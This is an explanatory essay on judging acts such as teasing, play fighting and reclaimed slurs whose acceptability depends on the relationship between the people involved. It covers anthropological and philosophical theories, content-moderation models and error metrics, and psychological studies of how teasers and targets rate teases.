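# Judging acts whose acceptability depends on the relationship between the people involved

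## The same act between friends and between strangers

A relationship-dependent act is acceptable between some people and harmful between others, even though it looks or reads the same. Everyday examples include mock insults, rough play, and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. People judge such acts all the time without much thought, mostly because they know who is involved. Online platforms have made the judgment harder because moderators and software must assess exchanges with almost no information about the participants.

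A sister who sends her brother the message "you are so dumb" after he has locked himself out for the second time in a week is probably teasing him. A tease is a playful provocation aimed at something about the target. If he answers in kind, they are bantering, which means exchanging mock insults that both take as friendly. A stranger who posts the same words under the brother's photograph is most likely insulting him, because nothing between them supports a kinder reading. His boss may know him well and mean it lightly, but she has a say over his pay, and he cannot safely call her dumb in return. *Your spouse needs professional help* (Jurgens, Seth and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people rate messages across 49 kinds of relationship, gives this sentence as one that siblings or best friends probably say in jest and that would be inappropriate in many other relationships. The words mean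 the same thing in each case, but the relationship changes the brother's evidence about what the speaker intends and how much the remark can harm him.

As with an insult, whether a shove is acceptable depends on the relationship. A shove is part of the game when two brothers are play fighting, but it is an attack when it happens between strangers on a station platform. Unlike an insult, a shove can also break a wrist, even when everyone involved is friendly.

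Slurs disparage people for belonging to a group, and whether using one is acceptable depends less on friendship than on whether the speaker is a member of that group. Members (the in-group) sometimes use the word among themselves without contempt, or with pride, and it is then called a reclaimed slur. From anyone else (the out-group), the same word usually sounds like the original insult. A written post often gives no sign of which group its author belongs to. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of tweets containing slurs, therefore had annotators first assume that the author was in-group and say what kind of reclamation, if any, they saw. The annotators then judged whether the use was derogatory without assuming anything about the author.

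### Four things that "relationship" can mean

Theories of teasing and of slurs offer reasons why the relationship changes the act, but "relationship" can mean at least four things: closeness, a difference in power, shared group membership, and what the two people have come to accept from each other. These often occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

Closeness has several parts, which don't always occur together. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, reviewed linguistic studies of "distance" between speakers and found the word used for as many as six things, including frequency of contact, length of acquaintance, like-mindedness and liking. Old friends tend to have all of these, but colleagues who have worked together for many years may still be rivals who dislike each other. If one of those rivals says "You are so dumb" to the other, the remark lacks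 the goodwill that a friendly reading needs, however well they know each other. Jurgens and colleagues report something similar for the remark "At least you called him by his correct name", which can be encouragement after a mistake when it comes from a supportive spouse but can otherwise be a quiet insult.

Spencer-Oatey quotes a classic definition of power as the degree to which one person can control the behaviour of another. People can be very close and very unequal in power, as parents and small children are. An observer also can't predict from power alone which remarks people will excuse. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, people regard cruel comments about weight and appearance as permissible from their parents and taboo from their colleagues, even though a parent usually holds far more power than a colleague does. Comments that people consider permissible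 can still hurt the child. It also matters which person has more power. The annotators who worked with Jurgens and colleagues often found a blunt "you made a mistake there" inappropriate when the listener had the higher status.

People can belong to the same group without knowing each other. When a gay man posts a slur in reply to another gay man he has never met, he may be reclaiming the word, but they have no friendship to support that reading. Close friends can also belong to different groups, and it is an open question whether their friendship makes it at all acceptable for the out-group friend to use the slur.

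The last and most specific sense is what this pair has come to accept. Two strangers who agree to spar at a boxing gym have accepted punches from each other. A brother and sister who insult each other daily may both know that jokes about his stammer are off limits. An outsider who knew only that they were close siblings of equal standing would wrongly judge such a joke acceptable.

There is decent evidence that closeness alone is a poor guide to how wrong people will judge an act to be. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (2021), Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues asked 423 Americans how far 20 common relationships ought to provide care, reciprocity, hierarchy (coordination between unequals) and mating. The boss and employee, for example, averaged about 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care on a scale with its midpoint at 0. Another 1,320 people then rated how wrong 12 acts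 would be within one of ten relationships. A statistical model based on the first group's expectations accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the average wrongness ratings, against 44 percent for a model based on closeness, and closeness had no statistically significant link to those ratings. The acts were mild failings, such as walking away from someone who is crying, so the finding extends to insults and shoves only by analogy. It also concerns types of relationship rather than particular ones. Jurgens and colleagues concede the same limit in their own data, where a label such as "spouse" leaves out the couple's history, their culture, and whether they are at home or in public.

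### What an onlooker can see

An onlooker is anyone who judges an exchange from outside it, whether a bystander, a moderator or a model. A bystander in the room hears the tone of voice and sees the target's face. An onlooker to a written exchange usually has only the words and perhaps an account name, without the tone or the history between the two people. The target's reaction may appear in a later reply, but that is too late for a system that screens messages before delivery.

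Human moderators face this problem daily. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. She notes that standard review tools may not show all the relevant information, and that moderators who spend longer on an ambiguous case risk hurting their performance figures. One participant said that much harm happens between friends, and added, "It's sometimes hard to tell the difference between friendly banter and true harm."

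Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021) argue in *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* that a harsh comment is less worrying when the talk around it is friendly, so anyone who labels it should see the earlier exchanges. They add that collecting only what the sender and the recipient wrote to each other is too narrow, because abusers often tag a victim in a conversation they are having with other people.

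A moderation model is a program that scores or labels content so that a platform can remove, limit or review it. Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of short texts, and many studies use it as a baseline. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day of service.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective's score doesn't account for the sender, the target or their relationship. The sister's message and the stranger's message therefore get the same score. Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Ignoring the relationship fits oddly with that definition, because whether someone leaves depends a good deal on who was rude to them.

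OpenAI's moderation model for developers takes images as well as text. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines harassment as content that expresses, incites or promotes "harassing language towards any target", which leaves open when an insult between friends is harassing. The model assesses harassment from text only. OpenAI's current guide adds that the model does not classify audio, so it cannot take a laughing tone of voice into account. The guide's example is a single frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is correct because the category covers any depiction of violence, but for the same reason the score cannot distinguish an attack from two brothers wrestling. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

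Some moderation models receive the surrounding conversation. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a classifier that reads a private exchange and labels only its last message. But its instructions tell the model not to "overthink the tone" and to count apparently harmful words aimed at someone as definite harassment. When the exchange is banter, this rule discards much of the information the conversation could provide.

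An assistant, meaning a general-purpose chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT, sees whatever the user types, which can include a description of the relationship. A user might ask for an insulting birthday card and explain that she and her brother always talk like this. Unlike a scoring tool, the assistant can ask her a question, but it gets only her side of the story and cannot check it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, accepts that limit and holds that unverified context still counts. Such context can make a harmless reading more or less likely, and if the user lied, part of the responsibility moves to her. The document also suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Presumably, nearly all of the people who sent this request would want the card for the reason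 they gave.

When the question is what the assistant itself may say, the user can state what they accept. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that should generally take priority over the default policy against abuse. The model then has explicit permission from the target, which most onlookers never get. Developers can also use the same kind of language model as a moderator, in which case it has only the information the platform passes to it.

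### Counting the mistakes

An onlooker can judge acceptable content harmful (a false positive), as with the sister's tease, or judge harmful content acceptable (a false negative), as with bullying that passes as a joke.

Suppose a moderation model scores each of 1,000 messages between 0 and 1, and that 100 of the messages are harmful and 900 acceptable. The platform flags every message that scores above a cutoff called the decision threshold. The invented counts below show the same model at two thresholds.

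| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed (false negatives) | Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | Acceptable, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 810 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 880 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 150 messages, of which 60 are harmful, so its precision is 0.40. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the model flags, here 60 out of 100. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), a kind of average that is low if either is low.

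Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. At 0.5 the model and the true labels agree on 870 messages, or 0.87. But most messages are acceptable and the model passes most messages, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. If the model flagged the same number at random, the two would agree on "harmful" in 0.15 × 0.10 of cases and on "acceptable" in 0.85 × 0.90, which add up to 0.78. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.87 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or 0.41. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. A model that flagged nothing would agree with the labels 90 percent of the time and have a kappa of 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human judges when nobody knows the right answer.

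Raising the threshold to 0.8 flags 70 fewer acceptable messages but misses 30 more harmful ones. Whether that is better is a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, which F1 doesn't take into account. Researchers also have to choose thresholds. Jurgens and colleagues, for example, counted a message as toxic when Perspective scored it above 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues complain that such cutoffs are often arbitrary and unreported, and that a Perspective score doesn't measure how common or severe harm is. The private-messaging classifier's prompt sets a threshold in words by asking for a flag only if the model is "absolutely sure".

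Precision also falls when abuse is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were harmful and the model kept the same error rates as at the 0.5 threshold, it would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so its precision would be about 0.06. Sheth and colleagues warn that on real platforms, where harmless messages far outnumber toxic ones, a lower threshold can produce orders of magnitude more false positives than correct flags.

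All of these figures rely on someone knowing which messages are harmful, and that is the hard part when harm depends on the relationship. If the people who label the messages see only the text, they know as little about the relationship as the model does. A model could then match their labels perfectly while wrongly flagging every sister who calls her brother dumb.

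## Theories of why the relationship changes the act

In a 1940 essay, the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown described "joking relationships", in which custom permits, and sometimes requires, one person to tease or mock another, who must take no offence. The mockery may go both ways, or one person may do most of it while the other puts up with it. A typical example is the relationship between a man and his wife's brothers and sisters.

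Radcliffe-Brown explained the custom of joking insults between in-laws by their awkward position. Marriage ties them together, but they still belong to different families whose interests can clash. One way to keep the peace is strict respect, or even avoidance, which many societies expect between a man and his wife's mother. Another is to replace real hostility with a mock version that nobody is allowed to resent. A man may mock even a brother-in-law he barely likes, because the licence comes with the position. An onlooker who knows the custom can predict which insults will be accepted, but can tell little from the target's good humour about whether he minds, since custom requires him to take the insult well.

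Most friendships have no such explicit rules, so friends need another way to show that they aren't really fighting. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson addressed this problem in *A Theory of Play and Fantasy* (1955), after watching young monkeys play at a zoo in San Francisco. Their movements resembled combat, but neither monkey treated them that way. Bateson concluded that the monkeys must exchange some signal that means "this is play". The signal changes the meaning of everything done under it, so a playful nip stands for a bite but doesn't mean what a bite would. Two brothers play fighting send the same kind of signal when they grin or hold back their strength. Bateson also thought these signals were fragile. In a peace ceremony in the Andaman Islands, for example, each side lets the other strike it, and people could always mistake the ritual blows for real ones.

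The sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face helps explain what is at stake in insults between friends. Face is the favourable image of themselves that people claim through their behaviour in an encounter, and others usually help them keep it. An insult attacks the target's face. If the target laughs, he seems able to take a joke and the speaker seems friendly. Butler points out in *From bite to nip*, a study of teasing among friends, that a serious answer can make the speaker look abusive and the target look thin-skinned. People therefore have a reason to laugh at remarks that hurt them, so laughter is weaker evidence than it seems that the target didn't mind.

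Politeness can also threaten face when it doesn't suit the relationship. Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* gives the example of addressing a lover by a formal title. The title would be courteous between strangers, but it insults a lover because it suggests that the speaker sees the relationship as distant.

### How an insult can express closeness

The linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed a "banter principle" in *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983) to explain how rudeness can convey friendliness. Applied to the sister who tells her brother "you are so dumb", the reasoning goes roughly like this:

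1. Taken literally, the remark is rude.
2. The brother can see that his sister doesn't believe it, and that she knows he can see this.
3. He assumes that she had some reason for saying it anyway, and looks for another meaning.
4. People who are not close usually have to be polite to each other, while people who are close can often do without it.
5. He infers that she was rude because she considers them close enough for rudeness to be safe.

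Leech's condition was that the insult be obviously untrue. Some insults, such as obscene names, hardly make a claim that could be true or false, so for those the condition has to be that the speaker obviously doesn't mean them.

A lot of teasing contains some truth, which is a problem for Leech's principle. The brother did lock himself out twice. In the poker game that Butler recorded, a player called Bert told another, Fred, that he was the idiot who had kept raising and then folded, and Fred had done so. The principle can still hold if the contempt has to be untrue but the facts don't. But then the hearer must already know how the speaker feels about him, so closeness seems to be both what the insult conveys and what the hearer needs to understand it. This doesn't defeat the principle, because banter can confirm a friendship that both people already know about. However, an onlooker who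 doesn't know about the friendship can get stuck at step 2.

The psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues put more weight on how the speaker delivers the remark. In a 2001 review that drew on 58 empirical studies, they defined a tease as "an intentional provocation accompanied by playful off-record markers", where the provocation and the markers together comment on something relevant to the target. "Off-record" means that the speaker conveys something indirectly and could deny having meant it. Typical markers are wild exaggeration, a sing-song voice, a wink or a laugh. Because people don't talk this way when they are sincere, the target can tell that the words aren't meant literally. The provocation threatens the target's face, and the markers soften the threat. Teasing therefore ranges from clear play to something close to plain aggression, depending on how harsh the provocation is and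 how many markers accompany it. Bullies can also exploit the deniability by adding a laugh to a remark they mean.

Butler's recording of four fraternity friends who met regularly for poker does not fit this definition easily. They teased one another 34 times in 52 minutes, often with a straight face, and seem to have relied on a shared expectation that poker nights involve teasing. The target played along with 22 of the teases and answered only four seriously. Three of those four serious answers came from Stan, the newest member, and the others tended to tease him more when he answered that way. Fred, an established member, also mistook a joke for a serious remark. When Bert quietly told him to watch his swearing because of the camera, Fred apologised, and Bert had to explain that he was joking.

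Keltner and colleagues could reply that the markers were subtle rather than absent, and Butler allows for that. Four young men at one card table can't show how people tease in general, but they do show that close friends may drop the signals an outsider would look for. A lack of markers is therefore weak evidence of hostility between people with a shared history.

### Why slurs need a further explanation

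A tease mostly concerns the people involved, but a slur also disparages everyone else in the group it targets, and one friend can't accept that on behalf of all the others. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, gives another reason to think that banter doesn't fully explain friendly uses of slurs. Some slurs have acquired a complimentary meaning, but "jackass" has not, even though friends call each other that all the time. Ritchie's explanation is that slurs depend on a history of oppression, so it is a political act for the targeted group to appropriate one, even as a joke.

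Philosophers disagree about how a reclaimed slur works. Three cases help to separate their accounts:

- **The gay stranger:** a gay man uses a slur for gay men warmly to a gay man he has never met.
- **The straight friend:** a straight man uses the same word warmly to a close friend who is gay.
- **The contemptuous insider:** a gay man uses the word to sneer at another gay man.

Most of these philosophers think the gay stranger's use can be harmless, but Ritchie cites the writer Jabari Asim, who argued in 2007 that Black people who embrace such language remain shackled to the racist ideas behind it. People disagree more about the straight friend's use. Ritchie also quotes the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who holds that a white person in some relationships with a Black person should feel authorised to use the N-word, at least within that relationship.

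### Slurs as prohibited words

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in two 2013 papers that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, not because of anything in their meaning. When the targeted group objects to a word, anyone who keeps using it disregards the group's wishes. Some of these prohibitions exempt members of the group.

This view explains well why a slur can offend even when the speaker only quotes it. *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs* (Liu, 2021) describes a professor at the New School in New York who quoted James Baldwin's use of the N-word in class. A student protested, although the professor was not disparaging anyone.

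Prohibition also has clear implications for two of the cases. The gay stranger does nothing wrong because the exception covers him. The straight friend breaks the rule, even if he means the word kindly, unless the group has made an exception for people like him. Permission from his one gay friend wouldn't be enough, because one member can't lift the group's prohibition.

An insider who uses his own group's slur with contempt is a harder case. If the exception for insiders depends only on membership, it covers him too. A defender could limit the exception to friendly uses, which works, but an onlooker would then have to judge the speaker's intent as well as his identity. A defender could instead hold that the sneer is wrong for the same reason as any other cruel remark, but this leaves it unclear why sneering with a slur seems worse than sneering without one.

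Liu's main objection is that a word can disparage a group without being prohibited. A police officer lost his job after calling the Black baseball player Carl Crawford "Monday", a word nobody prohibits but which some people in Boston used as a secret slur for African Americans. Anderson and Lepore might reply that "Monday" isn't really a slur, because most English speakers have never heard it used that way. Liu answers that no sharp line separates private codes from full slurs. For example, an English slur for Italians began as the slang of immigrant workers in New York and spread gradually.

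A better reply accepts Liu's distinction between derogating a group and offending people, and uses prohibition to explain only the offence. This fits the straight friend rather well. According to Liu, a speaker's intentions can make a slur non-derogatory but can't stop it from offending, so the straight friend may derogate nobody and still offend people who hear him.

### Echoing the people who use the slur with contempt

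Claudia Bianchi (2014) treats reclaimed slurs as a kind of echo, an account that *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska 2021) sets out in detail. A speaker echoes a thought by representing it as someone else's while showing an attitude towards it. Someone who remarks on the "lovely sunshine" in the rain, for example, is echoing the weather forecast to mock it. Bianchi argues that a gay man who uses a homophobic slur among friends is similarly echoing the view that gay people deserve contempt, while making clear that he rejects it.

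In Bianchi's example, a gay man called Al uses a slur to tell his gay friend Bob that he is sure their new colleague Tom is gay. Bianchi argues that Al can be echoing even though he is asserting something, because he echoes only the contempt and still commits himself to the claim that Tom is gay.

On this account, group membership matters as evidence of the speaker's attitude. Irony only works if the audience can tell that the speaker rejects what he is echoing, and being gay is strong evidence that Al rejects contempt for gay people. The gay stranger can therefore use the word successfully if the other man knows he is gay. The straight friend may reject the contempt just as firmly, but he will find it much harder to make this clear. His friend may understand him while someone who overhears them does not. Bianchi allows exceptions for selected speakers in tightly controlled conditions, which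 a public post does not provide. The contemptuous insider does not reject the contempt, so his use of the word is an ordinary derogatory one. This account explains his case more neatly than the prohibition view does.

The strongest objection is that some uses express pride. Someone who ticks "queer" on a form is not mocking anybody, and Robin Jeshion, whose own account appears below, regards such uses as direct and sincere, not ironic. Bianchi concedes that people no longer echo anything when they say "gay" or "queer", because enough reclaimed uses have changed what the words mean. Jusińska goes further, treating echoing as part of how a slur gets a new meaning. This accounts for words whose new meaning is settled, but it is a less convincing answer to Jeshion's claim that activists were sincere from the start.

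Bianchi has since focused more on what reclamation achieves. In *Call me by my name*, a chapter on hate speech and identity, Bianchi (2024) argues that it can help targets form a positive identity and can disrupt the unfair norms that slurs reinforce.

### A second meaning

Perhaps the simplest idea is that a reclaimed slur has two meanings, one contemptuous and one friendly. Jeshion developed a version of this idea in 2020 and distinguishes two kinds of reclamation that treat outsiders very differently.

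In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word with open pride and present it publicly as a suitable name for themselves. "Queer" is the standard example. Jusińska describes activists at the 1990 Pride parade in New York handing out a flyer headed "Queers Read This", which urged people to reclaim the word as a form of resistance. In insular reclamation, members mainly use the word to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they don't offer it to outsiders. Jeshion's example is the N-word. She thinks insular reclamation starts out much like mock insults between friends, not necessarily with a political aim, and becomes deliberately political later.

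Both kinds develop in the same way. A word has an established use, some speakers depart from it, others imitate them, and eventually the new use becomes a convention too. The old meaning may disappear, but the two often coexist for a long time.

Under Jeshion's distinction, who can use a word's friendly meaning depends on how the word was reclaimed. The gay stranger can use it after either pride or insular reclamation. The straight friend can use it after pride reclamation, because the group has in effect authorised outsiders to use the word, but generally not after insular reclamation. The contemptuous insider is using the old meaning, which is still available to everyone.

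Anderson and Lepore objected to two-meaning accounts in 2013. Anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river, so if a slur has a friendly meaning, it is unclear why an outsider can't use it in that sense.

Ritchie argues that the friendly meaning of a slur contains a hidden "we". Her example is a woman who says, "I'm going out with my bitches tonight." In its friendly sense, the sentence conveys that she is going out with her women friends and that "we women" are admirable for being women. Only a woman can use "we women" properly. Ritchie supports this with ordinary sentences such as "we get paid less than men", which a woman can use to mean that women get paid less, but a man can't. If a man tries to use the slur in its friendly sense, he fails, and people are likely to hear the contemptuous one. Ritchie chooses "we" over "I" because a woman who thinks poorly of herself can still use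 the slur to say something good about women.

In the plain version of the hidden "we" theory, the gay stranger can use the word and the straight friend can't, while the contemptuous insider can still use it with the old meaning. Ritchie suggests two ways the theory could allow for an outsider whom the group accepts. He might count as a member for that conversation, or he might literally be using the slur while everyone present understands that he means to show solidarity.

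In *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, Cepollaro (2017) objects that a scholar who talks about "queer studies" need not be including herself in any "we". Ritchie can answer this, because her account excludes words whose friendly meaning is already open to everyone. Cepollaro's other objection is harder to answer. To explain the case of the accepted outsider, Ritchie must appeal to his intentions and his standing with the group, and those might be enough to explain every case without the hidden pronoun. Ritchie, though, aimed only to show that people who believe in two meanings can answer Anderson and Lepore, not that theirs is the best theory.

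Any friendly meaning that praises people for belonging to a group also raises a moral worry. If it is wrong to look down on people for being gay, it may be a similar mistake to admire them for it. In *The Moral Status of the Reclamation of Slurs*, Cepollaro replies that, as with affirmative action, a temporary departure from equal treatment can be permissible when it counterbalances an existing injustice. So even if the worry is sound, it doesn't show that reclaiming most slurs is wrong.

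A newer alternative, Lo Guercio and Carranza's *A metapragmatic stereotype-based account of reclamation* (2025), explains reclamation through metapragmatic stereotypes, which are shared assumptions about what sort of person uses a word and in what circumstances. It does not require the word's meaning to change.

### Standing and shared practice

In a 2018 chapter, Luvell Anderson argued that in-group uses of the N-word are better explained by communities of practice than by shared identity. A community of practice is a set of people who regularly do things together and develop common values and ways of talking as a result. Within such a community, speakers can use the word to address one another in a way that outsiders can't.

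On this view, the answer for the gay stranger depends on whether both men belong to a community that uses the word this way. Two gay men from different countries or generations might not. The straight friend doesn't qualify just because one gay man likes him, but he might if he has long taken part in the community's life. For the contemptuous insider, Ritchie notes that Anderson thinks group members can use the N-word negatively, but with a different attitude from a bigot's, which is a more careful description than just "friendly" or "hateful".

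The theory's weak point is that it can be hard to tell who belongs. Strangers on the internet have done nothing together. A defender can say that people recognise a shared practice from someone's style and references without having met them, as fans of the same music do. This is plausible, but it makes membership a matter of degree, and the theory sets no threshold for an onlooker to apply.

Cepollaro puts less weight on identity. In her view, whether a speaker can acceptably use a slur depends on "authoritativeness", or how readily an audience will believe that the speaker rejects bigotry and means something positive. Belonging to the group is one of the safest ways to be believed, but not the only one. She imagines two gay men, John and Peter, who both use a slur for gay men in front of their friend Bob. John has spent his life fighting homophobia. Peter has told almost nobody that he is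 gay and avoids discussions of gay rights. Bob knows both men well, but Cepollaro expects him to accept John's use at once and feel uneasy about Peter's. Since both men are gay, group membership can't explain the difference.

She thinks there is nothing mysterious about a word whose available meaning depends on a relationship. The Italian sentence "Lei gradisce del tè?" can mean "Would you like some tea?" if the speaker and listener are on formal terms, but it will mean "Would she like some tea?" if they are on familiar terms. Both of them have to think they are on familiar terms.

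On this account, the gay stranger starts with an advantage but could still fail to convince. The straight friend could succeed with people who know him and fail with everyone else, so the same remark may be acceptable in a kitchen but not online. The contemptuous insider fails because he expresses nothing positive. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, support this more open view with cases in which out-group speakers successfully reclaim slurs under special circumstances. They conclude that the usual claim that only in-group members can reclaim slurs is an approximation.

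The best objection is that people can believe a speaker is sincere and still think he has no right to the word. Cepollaro herself describes a scene from the television series *Treme* in which a white man who identifies with the Black community uses the N-word in a bar with Black customers. Someone punches him, even though he is explicitly quoting a Black acquaintance. His sincerity may not have been the issue. Cepollaro can reply that authoritativeness also depends on what a person has lived through, and she notes that people who haven't suffered a kind of discrimination don't always seem entitled to express solidarity. This reply saves the account but makes it much less useful for predicting verdicts, because authoritativeness that includes belief, experience and entitlement can fit almost any verdict after the fact.

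### What an onlooker would need to know

These theories disagree about what an onlooker should try to find out. For example, the prohibition view and the hidden "we" make identity a condition of using the word, while Bianchi and Cepollaro treat it only as evidence of something else.

| Theory | Speaker's intent | Speaker's identity | Shared practice | Target's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking relationships | Matters little | Position relative to the target | Custom decides | Custom demands it, so it proves little |
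| Play signals and softening markers | Shown by the signals | Matters little | Can replace obvious signals | A playful reply helps to settle the meaning |
| Banter principle | The insult must be plainly unmeant | Matters little | A history of closeness helps | The target must see that it is unmeant |
| Prohibited words | Matters only if the exception requires goodwill | Decides who is exempt | The group's current rule | Not enough |
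| Echo | Rejection of the contempt | Evidence of intent | Helps the audience to recognise the irony | The audience must recognise the irony |
| Second meaning | Selects the meaning | Required for insular words | Whether the word has a friendly meaning, and for whom | Not enough |
| Community of practice | Separates friendly from negative uses | Not enough | Decides | Not enough |
| Authoritativeness | Must be positive | Strong evidence | The speaker's record and experience | The audience must accept the speaker |

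Moderators usually lack much of this information, which makes Bolinger's distinction between two kinds of justified offence useful. Offence is warranted when the remark morally deserves it, and rational when the hearer's evidence supports it. It can be one without the other. For example, a moderator who knows nothing about a pair of friends might rationally take a slur between them to be abuse and still be wrong.

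A reply from the target would help more in judging a tease than in judging a slur. If the brother insults his sister back, that is fairly good evidence that they are bantering, though people sometimes play along to save face. If the gay friend laughs at the straight man's slur, he may have understood it as affection, but other gay people who read the exchange may still have reason to object.

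## How participants and onlookers read teasing, slurs and play fighting

A friendly insult works only if the target realises that the speaker doesn't mean it. *Intentions in Teasing* (Kruger, Gordon and Kuban, 2006) reports that speakers tend to overestimate how clear they have made this. Its five studies, mostly with students at the University of Illinois, compared how teasers and other people judged the same kinds of remark.

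They had two reasons to expect disagreement. Teasers know what they mean, so they easily assume that a smile or tone of voice has conveyed it. People also give themselves more credit for good intentions than they give others. In an earlier experiment by Kruger and Gilovich, participants earned money for charity by keeping a hand in painfully cold water. They rated their own altruism mostly by how long they had intended to last, while observers rated it by how long the participants actually lasted.

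### How teasers and targets rate a tease

Psychologists already knew that people enjoy teasing more than being teased. Keltner and colleagues reported in 1998 that both romantic couples and fraternity members remembered more negative emotion from being teased than from teasing. But the two sides may still see the tease the same way, just as a punch on the arm feels worse to the person it lands on even if both people agree about how hard it was. Kruger and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the tease itself as well as their feelings about it.

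For the first study, experimenters went door to door and recruited 35 pairs of roommates. One roommate in each pair wrote about a time they had teased the other. The two then separately rated how humorous, light-hearted, mean, hurtful and annoying the tease was. The table gives the combined ratings from this study and the next three, on a scale from 1 to 11 where higher numbers mean a more benign tease.

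| Who judged the tease | Teasers | Targets or readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roommates | 7.77 | 6.82 | 0.95 |
| Couples, man teasing woman | 8.23 | 7.97 | 0.26 |
| Couples, woman teasing man | 8.27 | 7.71 | 0.56 |
| Friends and family | 8.49 | 6.53 | 1.96 |
| Readers who saw only the words | 7.61 | 6.61 | 1.00 |
| Readers who also saw the teaser's stated intention | 7.52 | 6.79 | 0.73 |

The gap between the roommates' ratings was 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The roommates often agreed about which teases were worse, with a correlation of 0.55 between their ratings. The targets' average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 6, so a typical target apparently found the tease fairly friendly, but less friendly than the teaser thought.

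Because the teaser always chose the incident, the roommates might have rated unusually funny teases. In the second study, Kruger and colleagues therefore asked each partner in 35 heterosexual couples to recall one tease they had delivered and one they had received, and each couple rated all four. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant, and it didn't depend on who had remembered the tease. No teaser rated their own intentions below the midpoint, and targets rated those intentions as less kind than teasers did. Targets also thought "just kidding" mattered less.

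The gap among friends and family looks much larger (d = 0.92), but it comes from a weaker comparison. In that study, 42 students described a tease they had delivered and 45 others described one they had received, so the two groups rated different incidents. The targets may have remembered nastier teases. Kruger and colleagues doubt this because the choice of incident made no difference among the couples. That is reasonable, but couples who take part in a study together may avoid mentioning their worst examples.

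Two independent coders also rated how harsh the teases from friends and family were. Targets disliked the harsher teases more, but teasers rated them more favourably, perhaps because harsher jokes get bigger laughs, which teasers remember. Kruger and colleagues call the result paradoxical and want it replicated before anyone relies on it. The topic of the tease seemed to matter too. Teasers' ratings averaged 8.78 and targets' 5.59 for teases about physical appearance, compared with 7.90 and 7.21 for teases about behaviour. But some of these groups were tiny, with only five teasers in the behaviour category, and the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance.

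Recalled incidents are real teases between people who know each other, but nobody recorded them. The written accounts leave out most of the delivery, and both people may have revised their memories to suit themselves.

### Telling onlookers what the teaser meant

If onlookers misjudge teases because they don't know the teaser's intentions, learning those intentions should help. In the fourth study, 315 students wrote down the exact words of a tease aimed at a friend, roommate or relative. About half of them also explained what they had meant by it. Another 315 students each read one of these accounts and rated the tease, knowing that the two people were close.

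The explanations narrowed the gap from 1.00 to 0.73, a reduction that just missed statistical significance. Only 0.18 points of that reduction came from readers, who rated the teases higher if they saw an explanation. The other 0.09 came from the teasers, who rated their own teases slightly lower if they had just explained them.

One likely reason is that almost every teaser claims to have meant well. In this study, all but 7.6 percent rated their intentions above the midpoint, although their answers were anonymous. Because nearly everyone makes this claim, readers can't learn much from it about which teases were kind and which were cruel, even if most teasers are honest. Readers also gave good intentions slightly less weight than teasers did, whether or not they had read an explanation.

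In their fifth study, Kruger and colleagues assigned the teasers' intentions. Groups of three students had a ten-minute "get to know you" conversation in a laboratory. One student then wrote a personality description that teased another, while the third served as a neutral observer. The experimenter told some writers to rib the person playfully, as they would someone they liked, and others to bring the person down a peg, as they would someone they didn't much like. All three students then read and rated the description.

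On a scale from 0 to 5, the friendly writers rated their intentions at 2.94 on average and the hostile writers at 1.46. The targets rated those intentions at 2.69 and 2.10. They could therefore partly tell the two kinds of tease apart, but the difference between their ratings was only about 40 percent of the difference the writers reported. Targets misjudged the hostile writers most, believing they had meant better than they reported and rating their teases as kinder than the writers did. Friendly writers rated their teases slightly more favourably than their targets did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

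The observers' ratings did not differ significantly from the targets' on any measure, so being the target gave people no detectable advantage over an onlooker who read the same words. This result applies most directly to strangers who exchange text. Old friends can draw on years of shared history, and a target who is teased in person also hears the teaser's tone and sees their face. The task was also artificial, and several writers felt uncomfortable mocking someone they barely knew, which may have lowered their ratings of even the friendly teases.

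### Slurs between friends and between strangers

Experiments on slurs have mostly asked onlookers to judge descriptions of other people. In one pair of experiments, White observers found a White person's use of the N-word towards a Black person less offensive when the two were friends than when they were strangers. They also found the form ending in "-a" less offensive than the form ending in "-er". The second experiment replicated both results, and the ratings correlated with the observers' own attitudes to expressing prejudice.

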